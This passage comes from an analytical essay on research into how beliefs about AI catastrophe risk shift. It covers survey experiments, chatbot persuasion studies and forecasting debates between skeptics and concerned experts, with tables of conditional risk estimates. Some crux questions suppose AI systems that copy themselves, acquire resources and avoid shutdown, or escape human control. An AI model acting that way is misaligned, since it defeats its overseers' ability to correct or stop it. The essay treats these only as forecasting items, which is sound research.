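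After the reading, the experts were slightly less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more likely to think technical researchers should be concerned about them, but both changes could have been due to chance. Field attributes the lack of movement partly to worldviews that resist new arguments. The study was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they split evenly (Field doesn't give the split). Answers to most statements had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. Even if earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, the effects of two texts would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments shifted the public's answers by less than 0.3 points.

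Field would have needed about 185 experts per text, or 740 altogether, to detect an effect of 0.25 points. At a response rate of 10%, that means emailing more than 7,000 people. The baseline text may also have been a poor choice, because it reported a way to block malicious uses, which is a reason to worry less. About a fifth of the sample dropped out before the final questions. If people who disliked an alarming text were more likely to leave, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

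In written comments on what they found implausible in the reading, two of the experts that Field quotes objected to extrapolating trends. One wrote that by the same logic Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors per chip, would eventually produce impossibly small transistors. So if the participants are experts, the early-arrival text in the specimen design should probably explain why the trend it relies on is likely to continue.

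### Did worry spread to other beliefs?

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Such distraction would be a negative spillover. They measured concern about immediate harms in several ways, and the table shows how reading the existential headlines affected each measure compared with reading nothing.

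| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can or will AI cause them? (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Same question (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Same question (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Same question (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| How great would their impact be? (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
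| Same question (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

One of the seven results suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reasonably concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

On the five-point question, concern about immediate harms rose by 0.18 points when concern about existential harms rose by 0.28, a spillover ratio of 0.64. In the third experiment the ratio was 0.48, and on the ten-point scale 0.45. Hoes and Gilardi don't calculate these ratios, which are imprecise. Even if the third experiment's effect on existential concern were known exactly, its ratio on the five-point scale could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Still, the estimates are well above the near-zero ratio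 from the political op-eds.

Ana's catastrophe estimate also gave a ratio of nearly a half, but for a premise of the catastrophe. Biased decisions and misinformation are not premises of human extinction, so becoming more worried about extinction gives people much less reason to become more worried about them. The pattern looks more like the effect of a message that raises one specific concern and also makes people somewhat more alarmed about AI in general, as in the mixed message under a shared disposition. Hoes and Gilardi's factor analysis also fits this explanation. Ratings of existential and immediate harms reflected two separate factors, so a single disposition cannot account for all the answers, though one could still influence both factors.

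Another explanation is plausible, because the question was partly about what AI is capable of. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may conclude that it is more powerful than they had thought, and therefore more able to spread misinformation or replace workers. They would still be making an inference, but from a belief about AI's abilities rather than from the risk of extinction.

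The University of Zurich's announcement of the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, emphasises that people distinguish theoretical dangers from tangible ones. They did rate immediate harms as more likely. But people can rate two dangers differently and still become more worried about both after reading about one.

Hoes and Gilardi's data are public, and two further comparisons could help. Comparing readers of existential headlines with readers of positive ones would remove any effect of just having read about AI. Before the third experiment, the researchers also asked how important other societal issues were. If the existential headlines also made people more concerned about issues unrelated to AI, the headlines probably made people gloomier in general.

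Hou and colleagues' warnings had more selective effects. They made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe, but didn't change their views on jobs. Views on who is responsible when AI causes harm hardly changed, and the results on whether humans might lose control of AI were inconclusive. If readers had just become gloomier about AI in general, their views on jobs should have changed too, so the pattern is some evidence against that explanation. It doesn't show that readers inferred their doubts about testing from the warnings, because texts about catastrophic risk may well discuss the limits of safety testing directly.

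The result on testing has another weakness. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions described harder problems, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. But another 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, and comparing their change in confidence with the first group's would largely solve this problem. The data for this comparison are also public.

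Those 718 people were in the main experiment, which tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. They read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human-like language, for example by referring to how models "think and make the decisions they do". The others had the same content but referred to the "mechanisms" behind the models. Hou and colleagues then compared the groups on 13 outcomes, including loss of control, the replacement of workers and the value of safety testing. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

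This is mildly reassuring for anyone writing messages about a single crux. Writing that a model "decides" in an early-arrival text and "computes" in a late-arrival text probably won't produce a spillover. But Hou and colleagues chose neutral articles for the main experiment, so they did not test whether ominous language makes people more worried when the evidence stays the same.

A frightening text about AI might make people *more* hopeful about one crux, whether the United States and China will cooperate. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot study in which 42 people from a LessWrong chat group estimated the chances of four cooperative actions by the two governments. A random half first read about a hypothetical national crisis driven by AI, which may have raised their estimates. People could sensibly think that a visible scare would push governments to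 act. If the text had made them more pessimistic about everything, their estimates would have fallen.

But with about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Readers may also have answered as if the crisis had really happened. If so, they gave a probability conditional on the crisis, and their view of how governments will actually behave may not have changed.

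### Conversations about AI risk

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a conversation with an AI system about one of the cruxes. The nearest attempt is a public chatbot that argues for taking AI risk seriously, which its makers describe in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Users rate how much the chatbot changed their minds, but there is no comparison group, and the makers worry that those who leave a rating may not be typical. Some users gave the lowest score because they already agreed, while some AI safety researchers, who presumably also agreed already, gave positive scores.

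*DeliberationBench* (2026) has a much better design, though it did not test these beliefs. Its researchers randomly assigned three quarters of participants to discuss a policy topic with a language model and the rest to chat with one about travel. Six of the twelve topics concerned how chatbots interact with people. The researchers considered the travel conversations especially important for those topics, because using a chatbot could itself teach people something about AI.

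Conversations on other subjects suggest how much easier spillover would be to detect. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One openly persuasive conversation about an economic policy shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. If a conversation had the same effect on catastrophe estimates, and their standard deviation was 25 points, they would move by 9 points. People who reasoned like Ana would then raise their probability of unintended goals by about 4 points, which a study that had everyone's earlier answers could detect with around 280 people per group. If they raised it by only half as much, the study would need about 1,100 per group.

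Those figures depend on participants sitting through an argument. In another group of Kalla's experiment, the chatbot quietly argued against people's views whenever the subject came up naturally, and eight weeks of this moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations. A large effect in a survey would still help researchers study how beliefs connect, but it would not mean that everyday chatbot use is changing people's views on AI risk.

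*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it.

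If a model argued for catastrophe in general, that extra information would cause leakage, because the model's case would include claims about alignment and regulation. An experiment could instead have the model argue that one particular route to catastrophe, such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, is likely, and then ask about unintended goals and power-seeking. Someone who becomes more worried about terrorists has little reason to change their mind about either, so if their views on those also became more pessimistic, a general change of mood would be a better explanation than inference.

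## Long debates between forecasters who disagree about AI risk

The experiments on AI risk gave people at most an hour of argument. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute gave forecasters weeks or months to change each other's minds, and in one, participants also stated how each crux would change their catastrophe estimate. The institute did not randomly assign anyone to join a debate, so we don't know what participants would have thought without one. But the participants were informed and had time to work through the implications of each crux, so they should be among the people most likely to infer the danger of AI from the cruxes.

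### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other global dangers took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast dozens of events, debated their reasons and could earn money for persuading others. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

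The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Thinking that AI will be hard to align is little reason to expect a nuclear war, so reasoning from the AI cruxes probably doesn't explain much of this pattern. A disposition that affects all these estimates, such as a low opinion of how well governments handle danger, explains it more easily.

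The pattern could also come from combining two groups, because the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every extinction risk. Suppose estimates for AI and nuclear war were unrelated within each group, but the experts' averages were one standard deviation higher on both. Combining the groups would then produce a correlation of about 0.2. The dangers also overlap, so someone who thinks AI will help terrorists design pathogens has good reason to give higher estimates for both AI and biological risks.

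It is also hard to explain by general pessimism why the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, because the pessimism would have to affect estimates for AI much more than those for nuclear war. More likely, the groups also disagreed about something specific to AI.

### Eight weeks on one question

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the two sides had not engaged enough, or that nobody had made the best case for AI risk. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

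The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had each put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Everyone debated on a forum, and every two weeks each skeptic had a video call with a concerned participant in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts who took the risk seriously.

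| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

(The table leaves out a sixth skeptic whose estimate rose only because they had made a typing error at the start.)

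The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth when measured in percentage points, but by only 8% in log-odds. Most of the extra reading and expert advice supported concern, but the skeptics did not clearly become more concerned, since their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

Scholars who debate other subjects this way don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participants in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

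### Why the concerned group became less worried

If the six concerned participants who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. So something probably made the group less worried, but it may not have been the skeptics.

Three of the six told Rosenberg and colleagues that they had become more hopeful about how society would respond to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to pay attention. One of the three cut their estimate from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and the third from 21% to 18%. If these were their final answers, their changes account for about 38 of the 51 points by which the group's estimates fell in total, with more than half of the total fall coming from the first person.

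One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which may well have come from the debate. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, so they had not necessarily become less worried about AI. The third gave no reason.

Three people changed their minds about one crux and reported lowering their catastrophe estimates as a result, which is some evidence of inference. The pattern is also more selective than a change of mood would produce. If GPT-4 had mainly made them expect AGI sooner, most of them should have become more worried. But people are not always right about why they changed their minds, and the news in those months was relevant to several cruxes at once. The third participant also mentioned thinking more deeply about regulation, so the project itself may have contributed.

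The changes were also larger than the group's stated conditional probabilities would suggest. On one question about AI regulation, the median concerned participant gave a 36% chance that the rules would pass, and put the risk of catastrophe at 18% if they did and about 28% if they didn't. By Jeffrey's formula, the chance that the rules pass would have to rise from 36% to nearly 90% to lower the catastrophe estimate by 5 points. These are only medians, and public attention could reduce the risk in ways that one regulation question doesn't cover. Even so, someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 30% within two months has probably changed their mind about more than whether one set of rules will pass.

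### Two groups with different cruxes

Participants and staff suggested about 250 cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. All but one would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a yes was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be after a yes. Rosenberg and colleagues used these numbers to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate of catastrophe. A crux has a high value only if the answer could change that estimate a lot and is reasonably uncertain. For example, skeptics would raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first. But they thought the chance of this was only about 0.25%, so they expected to learn little from the question.

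The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe after each answer.

| Question about what happens by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Skeptics, if yes | Skeptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their catastrophe estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
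| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI-caused extinction at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters give more than a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

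The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment. The skeptics cared more about deadly technology and about AI systems that seek power, partly because many of them thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Near-term economic growth, which people often debate, made no difference to the median person in either group.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. Some skeptics expected many smaller tasks to still need people, slow progress in robotics, or a decision not to deploy the technology widely. A text that persuades a skeptic to expect AGI by 2035 might not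 change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, because they think the dangerous stage comes much later.

### The best shared crux

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated a *value of discrimination*, which is how much the answer to a question should narrow the disagreement between two people. They calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Across its two versions, it was the most useful question for 49 pairs.

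The median pair on this measure was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases). Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

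A yes would widen the gap and a no would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's views into a 22% chance of a yes, and expected the gap to shrink to about 21.5 points. (Simply averaging the two gaps gives 21.7. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

This improvement of about one point comes entirely from the pair's disagreement about how likely a yes is. A consistent person cannot expect their own estimate to fall on average, because the possible rises and falls balance out. If we use Yael's 31.5% instead of 22%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. For a single question to do much better, the two people would have to disagree strongly about the answer, and at least one of them would have to change their estimate a lot depending on it. Blake and Yael disagree by only 16.5 points about the answer, and Blake's estimate would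 hardly change with it.

Answers to other questions could increase disagreement. Answering the question about alignment researchers should widen the gap for its median pair from 30 to about 33 points. Both participants thought the answer was likely to be no, which would make the concerned participant more worried but wouldn't change the skeptic's view.

The cruxes could still be important even though each had a small effect. Most of the questions covered only the years to 2030, and participants did not estimate the risk given several answers at once. Ten cruxes that each narrow the gap by a point might together narrow it by ten points, or by two if they mostly provide the same information.

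### Why they still disagreed

At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that these lists closely matched what the other group had written, which suggests that the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding.

The two sides also had a deeper difference in how they approached the question. Skeptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive alongside something much more intelligent. People with these different starting points can make similar judgements and reach opposite conclusions. If extinction requires five independent events that each have a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five such events, the probability of extinction is about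 97%.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. This trust could affect beliefs about both difficult alignment and power-seeking, because the cases for both rely heavily on theory and someone who distrusts such arguments will tend to doubt both. But trusting these arguments is not the same as being pessimistic. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The skeptics' median was higher than the concerned group's, at 4% compared with 2%, for a large fall in human well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI.

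Alternatively, the small changes may have been reasonable because participants got little new evidence. Many of the arguments were familiar, and nobody could observe the outcome. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect a large increase, since even a 10% chance of rising to 1% would require the estimate to fall to zero in all other cases.

But learning that thoughtful people disagree is itself evidence. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% thinks there is a 1% chance that the concerned group's 25% is right. Weighting the two estimates accordingly gives about 0.35%, more than three times the original estimate. The median skeptic ended at 0.12%, which corresponds to giving the other side less than a one in a thousand chance of being right, though some skeptics may have already allowed for this disagreement in their first estimate. Two months of discussion hardly seems enough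 to justify so much confidence.

Karger and colleagues similarly think the tournament's participants were more likely looking for evidence to support their existing views than weighing evidence impartially, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. This is consistent with biased reasoning, but someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by rapid change would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

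Both groups also trusted their peers. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become somewhat more worried if superforecasters changed their minds, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all if those researchers changed theirs.

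Participants may want to agree with their friends, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that they treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new evidence. That seems right to me, since a superforecaster's estimate in 2030 would reflect years of news about every crux. The project can't distinguish these two motives, but an experiment could do so by telling some participants only that a trusted group had become more worried, and giving others the group's reasons without naming the group. If the announcement changed participants' beliefs about several cruxes and the reasons changed their beliefs about only one, trust would explain much of the correlation between beliefs.

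I find a mixture of these explanations most plausible. Different standards of evidence explain why the same arguments persuaded one side and not the other, and distrust of the other side's judgement explains why each side gave so little weight to the other's disagreement. Both explanations are compatible with inference, because people can reason carefully from a crux once something changes their mind about it.

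### Comparing promised updates with actual ones

The conditional estimates are, in effect, participants' predictions of how they will respond to events. No published work appears to have checked whether they respond as predicted. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), which examines the accuracy of forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been answered, but not whether anyone changed their view of the risk afterwards.

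AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But people's accuracy on the 38 questions, many of which were not about AI, barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't yet use it to decide whose catastrophe estimate to trust.

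In the 2023 project, the median skeptic said their estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not. Skeptics who stayed at 0.1% after seeing that medal would therefore be doing roughly what they had said they would, so their reaction would not show that they are stubborn. Evidence that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would be a better test of stubbornness, because the median skeptic said it would raise their estimate to 1%.

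Researchers could ask the 22 participants for new estimates now, since some of the questions can be answered yes before 2030. But the researchers would have to allow for everything else that has happened since 2023, and participants never estimated the risk for combinations of events. A better approach is to ask forecasters for conditional probabilities shortly before an event, and for their catastrophe estimates shortly before and after it. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in November 2025, could do this because it questions the same experts repeatedly. If the experts whose conditional probabilities implied the largest changes also changed their estimates most, that would be good evidence that experts infer the danger from the cruxes.
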